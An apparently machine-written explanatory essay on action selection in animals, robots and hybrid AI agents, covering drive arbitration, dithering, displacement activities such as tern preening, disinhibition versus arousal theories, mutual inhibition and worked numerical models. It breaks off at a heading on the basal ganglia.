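# Conflicts between drives, behaviours and goals: what animal and robot action selection predicts about AI agents

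## What action selection is

Action selection is the problem of choosing which of several incompatible actions an agent (an animal, a robot or a computer program) performs now. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, wrote about it for decades under names such as decision-making and behaviour switching. Roboticists met it again once they built machines with more than one task. It also arises inside AI agents that have both an explicit objective and a trained controller, because the two can call for different actions at the same moment.

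Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, starts with the example of a zebra on the savannah. The zebra is short of food and water, so it has reason to graze and reason to walk to the water hole. It can also see a predator lurking nearby, which might not notice it if it stands still. Each action makes sense, but the zebra cannot walk and stand still at the same time. If the systems behind these actions all sent commands to the muscles at once, the result would be chaos, as Tyrrell points out, and none of the zebra's needs would be met.

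The choice is hard partly because the demands differ in kind. Tyrrell (1992) observes in *Defining the Action Selection Problem* that hunger returns every day but is seldom urgent, since an animal that puts off a meal for a while is unlikely to die. An animal may have to flee twice in one day and then not again for many days, but ignoring a predator even once can be fatal. A cliff edge only rules out some actions, without requiring any.

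An animal that always serves its larger need can also end up switching back and forth. Suppose it is about equally hungry and thirsty. After a few mouthfuls of grass, thirst is the larger need, so it walks to the water. A few gulps later, hunger is larger again, and it walks back. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this dithering. They propose persistence, which boosts the current winner so that a rival has to beat it by a margin. Dithering can arise even in a standard test that Girard and colleagues describe as the minimal scenario for evaluating a selection mechanism, in which their Lego robot had to survive on two resources.

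### Systems, drives and the shared body

A behaviour system is a set of related behaviours with a shared cause and function. Walking to fresh grass, cropping it and chewing it form one such system, because hunger triggers them and together they provide nourishment. Escape is another. The drive of a behaviour system is the current strength of its demand for action. The salience of an action is a single number for how strongly internal state and outside cues together support doing it now. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) uses such a number in its brain model. Writers use the two terms loosely, and a drive that already takes the sight of food into account is effectively a salience.

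All these systems act through the same muscles. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called this shared motor output, which competing systems cannot all use at once, the final common path. A robot has one too, since the circuits that steer it towards a target and the circuits that steer it away from a threat turn the same wheels. Some behaviours do not conflict. Most people can walk and chew gum at the same time, as Redgrave and colleagues remark, because legs and jaws are separate output channels, each with its own competition.

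An arbiter is the component or rule that turns competing demands into one action. It need not be a separate part of the agent. For example, the jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding, with few connections between them, and activity in the feeding net can directly inhibit the swimming beat. In *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, Prescott (2007) argues that jellyfish and their relatives largely lack dedicated arbiters, and that animals with more centralised nervous systems may have been forced to evolve them. A dedicated arbiter lets engineers add or remove a behaviour with less risk of disrupting the others.

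### A common scale for unlike demands

Hunger may register as a drop in blood sugar, thirst as a shortage of body water, and danger as the distance to a lion. These measures have different units, so an agent cannot compare them directly to decide whether to run. Redgrave and colleagues therefore require a central selector to compare all competitors in a "common currency". The selector itself can then be very simple. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), an experiment with a robot whose controller imitates part of the vertebrate brain, points out that such a selector needs no information about an option except its salience. The hard part is working out how much thirst a lion at forty metres outweighs, which happens before the selector compares the options and depends on weightings set by evolution and learning.

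If an arbiter picks the action with the largest single score, only the order of the scores has to be right, but if it adds scores, their sizes have to be right as well. Suppose hunger gives grazing a score of 0.9, while thirst and overheating each give the shady water hole 0.5. Picking the largest single score selects grazing, while adding the scores selects the water hole, by 1.0 to 0.9. Squaring every score keeps their order the same, but grazing now has 0.81 and the water hole only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so grazing wins under both rules.

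An animal can choose as if it used such a scale without having one. In *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2014) warns against confusing two claims. One is that an observer can describe an animal's choices as if they maximised a single quantity, which he calls an ultimate currency. The other is that something inside the animal represents that quantity and helps to produce the choices, which he calls a proximal currency. For example, the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it bumps into, including the eggs of other slugs, yet it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. Laying releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth, so the slug spares its eggs without weighing offspring against calories.

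The evidence for an inner scale is better in rats. Spurrett describes experiments by Shizgal and Conover in which rats chose between tasty fluids and direct electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values, a graded trade-off that a simple block on one behaviour would not produce. The final common path offers a further argument, though it is suggestive at best. Because the body is a bottleneck, a single measure of value is more likely to determine which behaviour is carried out. Some philosophers hold that certain values have no common measure, or that any amount of one outranks every amount of another. An agent that ranked values in the second way could still act without hesitation. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation* itself allows that brains may also select actions in ways that don't use salience.

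### Hunger, food in view, and how to combine them

Before feeding can compete with drinking, the agent has to combine the evidence for feeding into a single number, its preference for feeding (*P*). This depends on how short of food the agent is (*D*) and how good the food in view looks (*F*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Tyrrell shows that the two obvious formulas for *P* both go wrong.

Adding gives

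*P* = *D* + *F*.

Take a zebra with a full stomach standing in excellent grass, with *D* = 0 and *F* = 0.9. The sum is 0.9. If its preference for drinking stands at 0.8, the zebra goes on grazing, though it needs no food and does need water. Multiplying gives

*P* = *D* × *F*,

which cures that fault and brings in another. For a nearly starving zebra on bare ground, *D* = 0.95 and *F* = 0, so the product is zero. Any other demand, even a mild itch, would keep the animal from setting out to look for food, which is the one thing it most needs to do.

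A rule such as *P* = *D* × (*k* + *F*), with *k* a small positive constant, passes both tests because it yields zero for the full zebra and more than zero for the starving one. Tyrrell leaves the exact formula open and asks only that a mechanism be able to use different rules for different systems, since some cues seem to add and others to multiply. He also wants the cues graded. A sensor that detects only whether food exceeds 0.3 gives the same reading for a patch worth 0.35 as for one worth 0.95.

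Adding up drives and cues to score each behaviour can work in a small world, despite Tyrrell's objection. The robot in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* has five behaviours and two drives, loosely modelled on hunger and fear. Each behaviour's salience is a weighted sum of the drives, a few yes-or-no signals about walls, nests and objects, and a boost if the behaviour is already in control. The researchers tuned the weights by hand. In a four-minute run at a normal setting, the robot kept to the walls at first, then after about fifty seconds, as fear fell and hunger rose, went looking for the small cylinders that stood in for food. No two behaviours were fully in control at the same time. In a world this small, someone can adjust the weights until the bad cases stop appearing. Tyrrell's objection is presumably more serious when there are so many behaviours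 and cues that nobody can check every combination.

### Three things called "the goal"

An argument about whether an agent pursued its goal can stall on the word itself, which covers at least three different things.

An observer can judge an agent's actions by a standard that the agent itself need not represent. For Tyrrell, the most appropriate action is the one that maximises the animal's expected future genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that it passes on. He uses future fitness because an animal that sees a mate and a predator together usually does better to flee now and mate later. The fitness is expected because no animal can calculate exactly what its actions will lead to. Tyrrell could not score single decisions by this standard even in his simulated world, so he counted how often each simulated animal mated over its whole life and averaged over many lives.

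A set-point is the desired value of an internal variable, such as body water or temperature, to which a drive returns the animal. Drinking has a set-point, but escaping from a predator does not, because the animal isn't trying to keep the threat at a particular level.

A goal module is a component that explicitly represents an objective and that someone can read or change separately from the rest of the agent. For example, someone can enter a new address in the destination field of a navigation program without changing the maps or the steering.

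The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, sorts biologists' talk of goals along similar lines. Biologists may be describing a process that corrects itself towards an endpoint, describing behaviour that stems from a mental representation of a goal, or treating an organism as if it were an agent trying to maximise its fitness. His discussion of freshwater plankton shows that behaviour can hold a set-point without serving fitness. The plankton move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Okasha suggests that natural selection probably favoured this behaviour because of something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. An experimenter with a lamp could presumably lure the plankton to a depth where the light is at their usual level but predators are present.

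It is harder to say whether animals have anything like a goal module. Portia spiders take detours to reach prey they can no longer see. Experiments that Okasha reports trace this to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's view, although it looks like planning. Behaviour that reliably reaches an endpoint is therefore poor evidence that the endpoint is represented internally. The ethologist David McFarland denied that even human behaviour is truly goal-directed. Okasha finds no reason to go that far, and argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, evolutionary continuity makes it likely that they cause some of what other animals do.

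### Override

A hybrid agent is an AI agent that contains both a goal module and a learned policy, which is a trained mapping from situations to actions that need not use the goal module. Designs differ in how they connect the two. A component favours an action when it ranks that action highest. An override occurs when the goal module is working correctly and favours one available action, but the agent takes a different action that another component favours.

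An override happens when an agent's goal module ranks one action highest but its learned policy makes it do another. Suppose an office delivery robot's goal module holds the instruction to take a parcel to the third floor, but its policy was learned from months of deliveries, nearly all of them to the second. When the lift doors open at the second floor, the robot rolls out, even though its goal module ranks staying in the lift highest.

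The same wrong delivery could have other causes. If the dispatcher typed "second floor" by mistake, the goal module ranked rolling out highest and the robot acted on that ranking, but the goal was wrong. If a faulty sensor reported the third floor, the goal module again ranked rolling out highest, this time because it had the wrong information about the robot's location. If the lift does not run above the second floor and there is no other way up, the robot could not have done better. These cases look identical to someone in the corridor. Telling them apart requires a record of what the goal module ranked highest, what information it received and which actions were available. The repairs also differ. A corrected instruction, a new sensor or a working lift would not help the original robot, whose policy took control from a goal module that was right.

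The sea slug has no goal module, so it is not a case of override in this sense, although Spurrett uses the word for it. The hormone blocks one behaviour in favour of another. An override is not necessarily a mistake. For example, if the goal module holds only an address and ranks driving on highest, a policy that brakes for a child correctly overrides it.

Whether a goal module can lose in this way, and to what, depends on the arbiter. The simplest kind gives control of the body to the component with the strongest demand, so a goal module loses to any component with a stronger one. Redgrave and colleagues think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, settle conflicts like this. Other arbiters use fixed priorities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots in layers whose order he set in advance. A goal module in a low layer of such a robot cannot interrupt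 the layers above it, however much is at stake. An arbiter can also combine votes, letting every component score every action and choosing the action with the best combined score. Tyrrell compared several mechanisms in simulation, and a design of this kind did best, but only after he had replaced plain summing with a more elaborate rule and added penalties for time and uncertainty. If the arbiter simply adds the scores, a goal module can have the strongest single preference in the agent and still lose to a few components whose milder preferences agree.

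## Displacement activities: a third behaviour when two drives conflict

When two strong drives conflict, an animal sometimes does a third thing that seems to serve neither. This is a displacement activity, behaviour that seems irrelevant to the situation and that animals also show when frustrated or thwarted. *Remarks on the Original Sources of Displays* (Moynihan, 1955) gives two probable cases. A male three-spined stickleback whose courtship has stalled may begin fanning, a movement that normally belongs to parental care, and a black-headed gull that cannot get on with brooding may preen its feathers or work at its nest. People do something similar when they scratch, yawn or play with their keys under stress.

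The ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Adriaan Kortlandt independently drew attention to displacement activities in 1940, but there is still no firm rule for recognising them. According to *Displacement Activities and Arousal* (Delius, 1967), observers use the label when a movement fits poorly with what the animal does just before and after, or when its usual causes seem absent or weak. Early writers also hoped to recognise displacement by its form, since the movements could look incomplete or badly aimed. *A modest proposal* (Maestripieri, Schino and colleagues, 1992) explains that form proved unreliable because a displacement movement can look identical to the same movement in its normal setting. Observers therefore have to rely on context, and if they misread it, they will count displacement activities that aren't there.

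Redirected behaviour is easy to mistake for displacement. In redirection, a drive produces its normal movements but aims them at the wrong target. Moynihan cites a prairie falcon that a human had disturbed at its nest. The falcon was ready to attack but too afraid to attack the human, so it pounced on a passing barn owl and a passing raven. If it had started preening instead, that would have been displacement, because preening belongs to a different behaviour system from attack.

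Some cases are hard to classify. When two herring gulls dispute a territorial boundary, one or both may tear violently at the grass. Tinbergen thought this was partly redirected aggression and partly displaced nest-building, because the gulls toss the grass away with a sideways jerk of the head that they also use when building. Moynihan was not convinced, because a gull might make the same jerk whenever it has something inedible in its bill.

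### Sparking over

The early theory treated motivation as a kind of energy. If something blocks a drive's usual outlet, the energy supposedly "sparks over" to another part of the nervous system and produces a different behaviour. On this view, the sex drive, not the parental drive, powers the stickleback's fanning. Nobody could explain how the energy moved from one part of the nervous system to another.

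Bindra (1959), in *An interpretation of the "displacement phenomenon"*, called the idea vague and ad hoc. He argued that a living animal that cannot do one thing will do something else, and that calling the second behaviour an outlet doesn't explain why the animal preened rather than ate. He did find one testable prediction in the theory, which was that a man who holds back his anger at his boss should be more likely to shout at his family that evening, because the energy still needs an outlet. Bindra predicted instead that a man who is not given to aggression when provoked at the office will probably not be aggressive at home either, and may cry on his wife's shoulder.

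Many of the supposed cases also had simpler explanations. Tinbergen's 1952 list included the song of skylarks that had just escaped from a falcon, but many birds sing when hostile, and a skylark is likely to be hostile after such an escape. Moynihan estimated that at most a third of the list were displacement activities in the usual sense. Most of what remained was preening, scratching and similar behaviour. The causes of these activities are especially hard to establish because an animal nearly always has some reason to do them.

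Ukai (1965), in *Displacement Activities in Hariyo-sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus microcephalus)*, tested the energy theory on a Japanese stickleback. Tinbergen had reported that males dig in the sand when their fighting drive is high. Ukai put two males in a tank with a partition between them. In the condition meant to raise the fighting drive most, they could not see each other clearly until both had built nests. The males then threatened each other a great deal and dug very little, which counts against the theory that digging is overflow from the fighting drive. Ukai thought the time left over from threatening explained the digging better than surplus energy did.

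Tinbergen also counted nest-building during courtship as displacement. In Ukai's tanks, a male stickleback that pushed the female back usually returned to the nest to build or repair it. Males also pushed females back when the nest was missing or incomplete. Since sticklebacks need a nest to mate, Ukai concluded that the building was not displacement.

### The preening terns

Van Iersel and Bol (1958), in *Preening of Two Tern Species*, proposed a mechanism that needs no transfer of energy. They first worked out how to judge the strength of a tern's preening drive. After bathing, terns preen in a certain order, which the researchers took to mean that some movements need a stronger drive than others. Head-shaking and preening of the breast and shoulders have low thresholds. Rubbing the head and preening the tail, the flight feathers and the inside of the wing have high thresholds and are also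 more complex. A tern that preens its tail therefore has a stronger preening drive than one that only shakes its head. The number of movements per minute rises with the thresholds, so it gives a second measure of the drive.

Van Iersel and Bol then looked at terns on the nest. Intense brooding suppressed preening and nest-building strongly, escape less, and aggression least. Escape in turn suppressed brooding and nest-building. When terns preened on the nest, brooding was usually weak, and the mix of preening movements was much the same as after a bath. The researchers saw no reason to call this displacement. The preening appeared because brooding, which had been suppressing it, had weakened. This release of a suppressed behaviour is called disinhibition.

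Other preening occurred around conflicts between drives. Brooding competed with escape when one parent relieved the other at the nest or during an alarm in the colony, and aggression competed with escape during gackering, a hostile display. Terns often shook their heads right after gackering. After escape behaviour they often made one or a few preening movements, either immediately or two or three minutes later. This preening could look frantic, and it contained more of the low-threshold movements than preening after a bath.

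Displacement preening occurred mainly when the strengths of the two drives were close to a certain ratio, which Van Iersel and Bol call "effective equality". The ratio need not be one to one, presumably because one drive may inhibit the other more effectively than the other inhibits it. When both drives were strong but one was much stronger, displacement preening was much rarer, though intense when it did happen.

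They explain both sets of observations in the same way. In a quiet bird, preening appears when brooding is weak. In a conflict, escape and brooding inhibit each other, so brooding is again weak and preening appears. Preening still needs a cause of its own, such as untidy feathers, because the conflict does not stimulate it. Theorists of sparking over had distinguished movements caused by their own drive from movements caused by another drive. If disinhibition is right, that distinction is unnecessary, since the preening drive causes preening in both cases.

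Rain wets a tern's feathers and gives it an ordinary reason to preen, so it offered a natural test. Rain increased preening in every situation, including conflicts, and increased head-shaking most. The increase was larger in situations where the terns already preened more in dry weather. If thwarted brooding or aggression powered displacement preening, there would be no obvious reason for rain to affect it.

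The study is less convincing where no conflict was visible. The opponent of a gackering tern sometimes shook its head without any sign of aggression or escape. Van Iersel and Bol counted this as displacement too, and inferred a hidden conflict. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if researchers can assume a hidden conflict whenever they don't observe one.

### A worked example

The hypothesis can be put into numbers. The ones below are an illustration, and nobody measured them in terns. Let *B* be the strength of the brooding drive, *E* the escape drive and *P* the preening drive, with *P* fixed at 3. Brooding and escape inhibit each other, and whatever is left of them inhibits preening at half strength:

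*b* = max(0, *B* − *E*)

*e* = max(0, *E* − *B*)

*p* = max(0, *P* − 0.5(*b* + *e*))

The small letters stand for what remains of each drive after inhibition, and max(0, …) means that a negative result counts as zero.

| Situation | *B* | *E* | *b* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brooding, slight alarm | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong brooding, serious alarm | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
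| Even conflict | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak brooding, no alarm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With *B* = 10 and *E* = 2, brooding keeps a strength of 8 and subtracts 4 from a preening drive of 3, so the bird does not preen. When *B* and *E* are both 10, they cancel out, and the unchanged preening drive acts at its full strength of 3. An arbiter that picked the largest drive would never choose preening here, because the other two are more than three times as strong. The last row shows the ordinary preening of a bird that is brooding only weakly. Rain also has roughly the same effect as it did in the colony. If it raises *P* from 3 to 4, the bird in the even conflict preens more, but the bird in the first row still does not preen.

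The example assumes that both brooding and escape suppress preening. Van Iersel and Bol report that brooding does so in terns, but they don't report the same for escape. The example includes it because otherwise a tern could preen while fleeing a predator.

There is a more serious problem with the arithmetic. In the even conflict, brooding wipes out escape with a strength of 10, and escape wipes out brooding with a strength of 10, although by then neither has any strength left. In a nervous system the inhibition would more likely be continuous, so that a weakened drive would also inhibit less. Suppose, then, that *b* and *e* are the current activities of the two drives and that each inhibits the other with a strength *k*. They settle where

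*b* = max(0, *B* − *k e*) and *e* = max(0, *E* − *k b*).

If both drives are at 10 and stay equally active, then *b* = *e* = 10/(1 + *k*). Together they reduce preening by 0.5 × 20/(1 + *k*), or 10/(1 + *k*). Brooding alone, with no alarm, would reduce it by 5. So if the preening drive is weak enough for brooding alone to suppress it, an even conflict can release it only when 10/(1 + *k*) is less than 5, which requires *k* to be greater than 1. At *k* = 0.5, the conflict suppresses preening more than brooding alone would, because the two partly suppressed drives together reduce it by 6.7. With *P* = 3, preening appears only when *k* is above about 2.3. At *k* = 3, each drive falls to 2.5 and preening reaches 0.5.

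But when *k* is greater than 1 the standoff is unstable. Suppose each activity moves towards its settling value at a speed equal to the remaining gap. While both drives are still active, the difference between them, *d* = *b* − *e*, then changes at the rate

d*d*/d*t* = (*k* − 1)*d*.

When *k* is below 1, any small difference between the drives fades. When *k* is above 1, the difference grows exponentially until one drive shuts the other down, as in a winner-take-all circuit, and the winner then suppresses preening as usual. With *k* = 3, preening lasts about 3.4 units of time if brooding is ahead by 0.01, and about 2.2 if it is ahead by 0.1. One unit is roughly how long a drive takes to respond.

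In this version, conflict releases preening only briefly, but for longer when the drives are more evenly matched. Both features fit the terns' behaviour. The birds often made only one or a few movements, and Van Iersel and Bol supposed that the release lasts longer when the drives are closer to effective equality. The model does not explain how a brooding tern gets into the standoff. If *k* = 3 and *b* is already 10, brooding holds escape at zero until *E* exceeds 30, so an alarm that raised *E* to 10 would have no effect on the bird. The alarm would also have to weaken brooding directly, or something else would have to interrupt brooding. The same arithmetic would apply to modules in a robot or an AI agent if they inhibited one another in this way.

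### Tension, with or without a conflict

In the terns, displacement preening generally became more frequent and more intense as both conflicting drives grew stronger. Disinhibition does not obviously predict this, because if two drives cancel out, their original strength should not matter much. In the worked example, weak conflicts even release preening more reliably than strong ones, because two drives that are both below 6 can never differ by enough to stop it. The energy theory can explain the tern pattern, because stronger blocked drives would have more energy to spill over.

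Van Iersel and Bol replied that strong drives are, on average, closer to effective equality. Whether this is true depends on how drives fluctuate. Suppose two drives count as effectively equal when neither is more than one and a half times the other, and each drive fluctuates up and down by 1. Two drives averaging 10 are then never further apart than 11 and 9, so they always count as equal, but two drives averaging 2 can reach 3 and 1, which do not. If the fluctuations grow in proportion to the drives, however, strong drives are no closer to equality than weak ones, since drives averaging 10 could then reach 15 and 5.

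Evidence from monkeys and apes also connects displacement with tension. Maestripieri and colleagues review studies in which female long-tailed macaques groomed themselves more when within a metre of the top-ranking male than when alone. After an attack, the victim scratches, shakes and grooms itself much more. The rate falls again if the two animals make peace, so ruffled fur is not the reason. Drugs also have the effects you would expect if anxiety were the cause. Lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, reduced scratching in female macaques living in groups, and an anxiety-producing compound increased it in rhesus monkeys strapped into chairs.

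Much of this fits disinhibition equally well. A macaque near a dominant male may want both to approach and to keep away. At a feeding site, rhesus monkeys of middle rank scratched most. Those at the top could take the food and those at the bottom could stay away from it, so the middle ranks presumably had the most evenly balanced drives. Lorazepam, too, might work by weakening fear, so that the two drives are no longer balanced. Disinhibition is harder to apply to a case with no apparent conflict, because it requires two opposed drives. In pairs of long-tailed macaques, the male's displacement activities increased around the time the female ovulated, and Maestripieri and colleagues suggest a general rise in his arousal.

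Bindra had already replaced sparking over with an explanation based on arousal, meaning how excited or calm an animal is. He proposed that any obstruction raises arousal, and that highly aroused animals fall back on whatever they have practised most, provided that the right cues are present. Birds preen a great deal, and they carry the cues for preening on their own bodies. This explains why displacement is so often grooming. It also implies that birds which preen more than others in ordinary life will preen more when aroused, a prediction Bindra thought experimenters could check.

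Delius went further and suggested that the displaced behaviour helps to lower arousal again. He had implanted electrodes in the brains of herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls and stimulated 202 sites with a weak current. Stimulating 37 of these sites made the gulls preen. Stimulation also made the birds relax, with fluffed feathers and closing eyes, at 54 per cent of the preening sites and 10 per cent of the other 165. It caused yawning at 49 per cent of the preening sites and 4 per cent of the others, and sleep at three of the preening sites and none of the others. About twenty-five further behaviours showed no such link to preening. In preliminary tests, two sedative drugs also produced preening and the behaviours linked to it.

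Delius concluded that preening belongs to a system that calms the animal and prepares it for sleep. Conflict and frustration raise arousal, the calming system responds, and the bird preens. Some species even fall asleep during a conflict, which he explains as the system overshooting. He admits that it is not obvious why preening should calm a gull, and suggests that it may distract the bird from whatever is exciting it.

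The stimulation data are good evidence that preening and drowsiness share parts of the brain. They are weaker evidence about displacement, since none of these gulls was in a conflict when stimulated. A theory of arousal also doesn't explain why the balance between drives mattered in the terns. A bird with two strong but unequal drives is presumably very aroused, yet it seldom showed displacement preening. The arousal theory would have to assume that an even conflict is more arousing than an uneven one. That may well be true, but disinhibition explains the result without that assumption.

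Anselme (2008), in *Abnormal patterns of displacement activities*, starts instead from the fact that displacement activities often look odd compared with the same behaviour in its usual setting. He argues that conflict or frustration interferes with the animal's attention, so it performs the movement badly. The terns' behaviour already has another explanation, which is that a conflict that releases preening only weakly or briefly should produce low-threshold movements such as head-shaking. Disrupted attention could still account for the frantic look of some displacement preening, which a weak release alone would not produce. The two ideas are compatible because one concerns why the third behaviour starts and the other how the animal carries it out.

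Displacement activities may also be useful. Falk (1977), in *The origin and functions of adjunctive behavior*, compares them with the excessive behaviours that animals develop when they receive food only at intervals. He proposes that both help to steady an activity, such as feeding, mating or care of the young, when it is in an unstable balance with the urge to escape. For example, a tern that preens for a few seconds has not abandoned its eggs. Natural selection could favour this effect whether disinhibition or arousal triggers the preening.

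### Evidence from neural circuits

Researchers can now switch particular neurons on and off to test whether grooming needs a release from inhibition or whether a direct signal is enough. Islam, Maejima and colleagues (2022), in *Paraventricular hypothalamic vasopressin neurons induce self-grooming in mice*, made one group of neurons in the hypothalamus sensitive to light. After a flash of light through an implanted fibre, mice began grooming within about four seconds and groomed for 91 per cent of the next ten minutes, against 3.5 per cent for control mice. Mice that had gone without food for a day normally spent most of their time eating when food was returned, but after the flash they stopped eating and groomed. Males that were pursuing a female also stopped and groomed. Silencing the same neurons with a drug reduced the time that undisturbed mice spent grooming from about 26 to 5 per cent.

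In the terms of the worked example, the flash raises *P*. With strong brooding and slight alarm, any *P* above 4 would produce preening, even though brooding and alarm don't cancel out. The experiment shows that direct excitation can have this effect in four mice with artificially activated neurons, but not whether conflict excites these neurons in nature.

Mu, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *A limbic circuitry involved in emotional stress-induced grooming*, studied grooming under more natural conditions. Rats groomed more after being restrained for twenty minutes, and the researchers found many active neurons in the lower part of the lateral septum, a region that links the hippocampus to the hypothalamus. Stimulating this area with light also produced grooming, but only after tens of seconds, during which the rats often reared up as if alarmed. In rats under emotional stress, activity in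 the area peaked before grooming began, and blocking the circuit greatly reduced the grooming. The rats preferred the side of a cage where they received the stimulation, which suggests it felt good or at least brought relief.

This is roughly what Delius would have expected, with alarm first and then a calming behaviour. But when Mu and colleagues stimulated only the septal neurons that relay input from the hippocampus to the hypothalamus, the rats groomed but seldom reared. The circuit can evidently produce grooming without first producing visible alarm.

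The septal neurons in this circuit are also inhibitory. They start grooming by inhibiting cells in the hypothalamus, so those cells, or others they control, presumably suppress grooming at other times. That would be disinhibition at the level of single connections. But it differs from the mechanism Van Iersel and Bol proposed, because a circuit that responds to stress lifts the inhibition, and two opposed drives do not have to cancel each other.

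Researchers still use a modest form of the older idea to explain ordinary grooming. Minkowicz, Mathews and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal ensemble activity in an innate naturalistic behavior*, describe grooming as a low-priority behaviour that occurs when more urgent behaviours are not suppressing it. Their undisturbed mice groomed for about 4 per cent of the time, in bouts of about twelve seconds. The researchers recorded from the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, and found groups of neurons that changed their activity when a bout began, when it ended or throughout. They did not set up competing drives, so the recordings do not explain why a bout began.

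The most detailed evidence that competing behaviours inhibit and release one another comes from fruit fly larvae. *Competitive Disinhibition Mediates Behavioral Choice and Sequences in Drosophila (2016)* traces the circuit behind a larva's response to a mechanical stimulus, which may be to startle, explore, or do one and then the other. Inhibitory neurons that connect to each other determine which behaviour wins. The circuit then removes inhibition from the winner, which keeps it going. Another connection removes inhibition from the next behaviour, which helps the larva move on to it. Both behaviours are sensible responses to the stimulus, and the circuit has no equivalent of a tern preening because brooding and escape have cancelled out.

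To test whether disinhibition or arousal causes displacement grooming in a vertebrate, researchers would have to keep an animal in a conflict between two equally strong drives and record from the circuits for both drives and for grooming. If disinhibition is responsible, activity in both drive circuits should drop just before grooming starts. If arousal is responsible, activity in both could stay high while a stress signal reaches the grooming circuit directly.

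## Winner-take-all selection in brains and robots

A winner-take-all arbiter gives the strongest competitor full control of the body. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* lists four requirements for a good arbiter. Other things being equal, it should prefer the most salient action. It should suppress the losers fully, so that they don't distort the winner's movements. It should switch cleanly, so that a competitor with a slight edge takes over quickly and completely. It should also let the winning action persist enough to prevent dithering.

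The last two requirements conflict if any lead counts as an edge. They are compatible if the arbiter waits until a rival leads by the required margin and then hands over control all at once. The right margin depends on how much is lost in switching.

### Dithering in numbers

Suppose an animal has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9. A minute of grazing lowers hunger by 1, a minute of drinking lowers thirst by 1, and the walk between grass and water takes two minutes. Neither need grows. The animal starts on the grass and switches whenever the other need is larger.

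After two minutes of grazing, hunger is 8 and thirst is still 9, so the animal walks to the water. It drinks for two minutes, which lowers thirst to 7, so it walks back. It keeps alternating between grazing and drinking, two minutes at a time, until both needs are almost gone. This takes 37 minutes, including 18 minutes of walking.

If the animal's current activity gets a bonus of 3 added to its score for as long as the need behind it is above zero, the animal grazes until hunger is 5, when a thirst of 9 beats 5 + 3. It drinks until thirst is 1, goes back to finish grazing, and returns to the water for one last minute. The whole sequence takes 25 minutes, including six of walking.

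The bonus also makes the animal harder to interrupt when there is a good reason to stop. While hunger is 10, grazing scores 13, so the animal keeps grazing even if a rustle in the grass gives escape a score of 12. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that the brain must amplify weak signs of danger enough for them to interrupt whatever the animal is doing.

If switching costs nothing, persistence has no value, and always serving the larger need is the best policy. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, studied what happens when the animal has to walk. Their simulated animal could be interrupted at any moment, and they then scored it by adding the squares of its two remaining deficits. Two deficits of 5 give a penalty of 50, while deficits of 10 and 0 give 100, so an animal that deals with one need and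 ignores the other does badly. The motivation for each activity, *v*, depends on its deficit, *x*, and on the rival motivation:

d*v*₁/d*t* = *c*₁ d*x*₁/d*t* + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₃*v*₁ + *c*₄*v*₂

A matching equation governs *v*₂, and the animal does whichever activity has the larger motivation. A negative *c*₃ makes a motivation decay, and a negative *c*₄ makes the two motivations inhibit each other. For every walking time and interruption rate that Marshall and colleagues tried, the best results came when both were negative and *c*₄ was lower than *c*₃, which made inhibition stronger than decay.

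With these settings, any gap between the motivations tends to widen, as it did between brooding and escape in the tern example. Here the instability helps by keeping the animal at one activity for longer. The benefit was moderate, with the best and worst settings differing by a little over 12 per cent on average.

### Mutual inhibition, fatigue and time-sharing

Ludlow had proposed a model of this kind in 1976. The current activity inhibits all the others until one becomes strong enough to exceed the inhibition, and that activity then inhibits the rest. *Old Tricks, New Dogs*, Blumberg's thesis on animated creatures that choose their own behaviour, explains how the strength of the inhibition controls persistence. If the strength is *g*, thirst takes over from a hunger of *H* only when it exceeds *gH*. With a hunger of 6 and *g* = 1.05, a thirst of just over 6.3 is enough, so the creature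 is likely to switch back and forth between eating and drinking. With *g* = 2, thirst has to exceed 12.

This margin shrinks as the current need falls, unlike a fixed bonus. When hunger is 1 and *g* = 2, the animal switches to drinking once thirst passes 2. With a fixed bonus of 3, it would keep grazing until thirst passed 4.

Strong inhibition can trap an animal in an activity that isn't working. A hungry dog that scratches at a closed door stays hungry, so nothing lowers the drive that keeps it there. Ludlow therefore added fatigue, a loss of interest that builds up while a behaviour is active. Suppose feeding starts with a score of 8 and loses 0.8 points every minute, while grooming has a constant score of 3. If we ignore inhibition for simplicity, feeding is still ahead after six minutes, at 3.2, but after seven it drops to 2.4 and the dog grooms. Blumberg suggests matching the loss of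 interest to experience. If scratching usually gets the door opened within a minute, the dog should give up soon after that.

Animals also sometimes perform a low-priority behaviour while a higher-priority one is still waiting. According to Blumberg, the ethologist David McFarland described this as time-sharing. Fatigue is one possible mechanism, and unlike the disinhibition that releases preening in terns, it doesn't require two drives to cancel each other out. In an agent with fatigue, a goal module would regularly lose control to less important behaviours even if its objective were always the most urgent. Short breaks could be harmless, but a break at the wrong moment could ruin the task.

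Mutual inhibition requires many more connections as the number of behaviours grows, because every behaviour must connect to every other. For *n* behaviours, that takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections, whereas a central selector needs only 2*n*, one from each behaviour and one back to it. Five behaviours need 20 connections with mutual inhibition and 10 with a central selector, while fifty need 2,450 and 100. Redgrave and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why vertebrates might have evolved a central selector in the basal ganglia.

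### How the basal ganglia release an action

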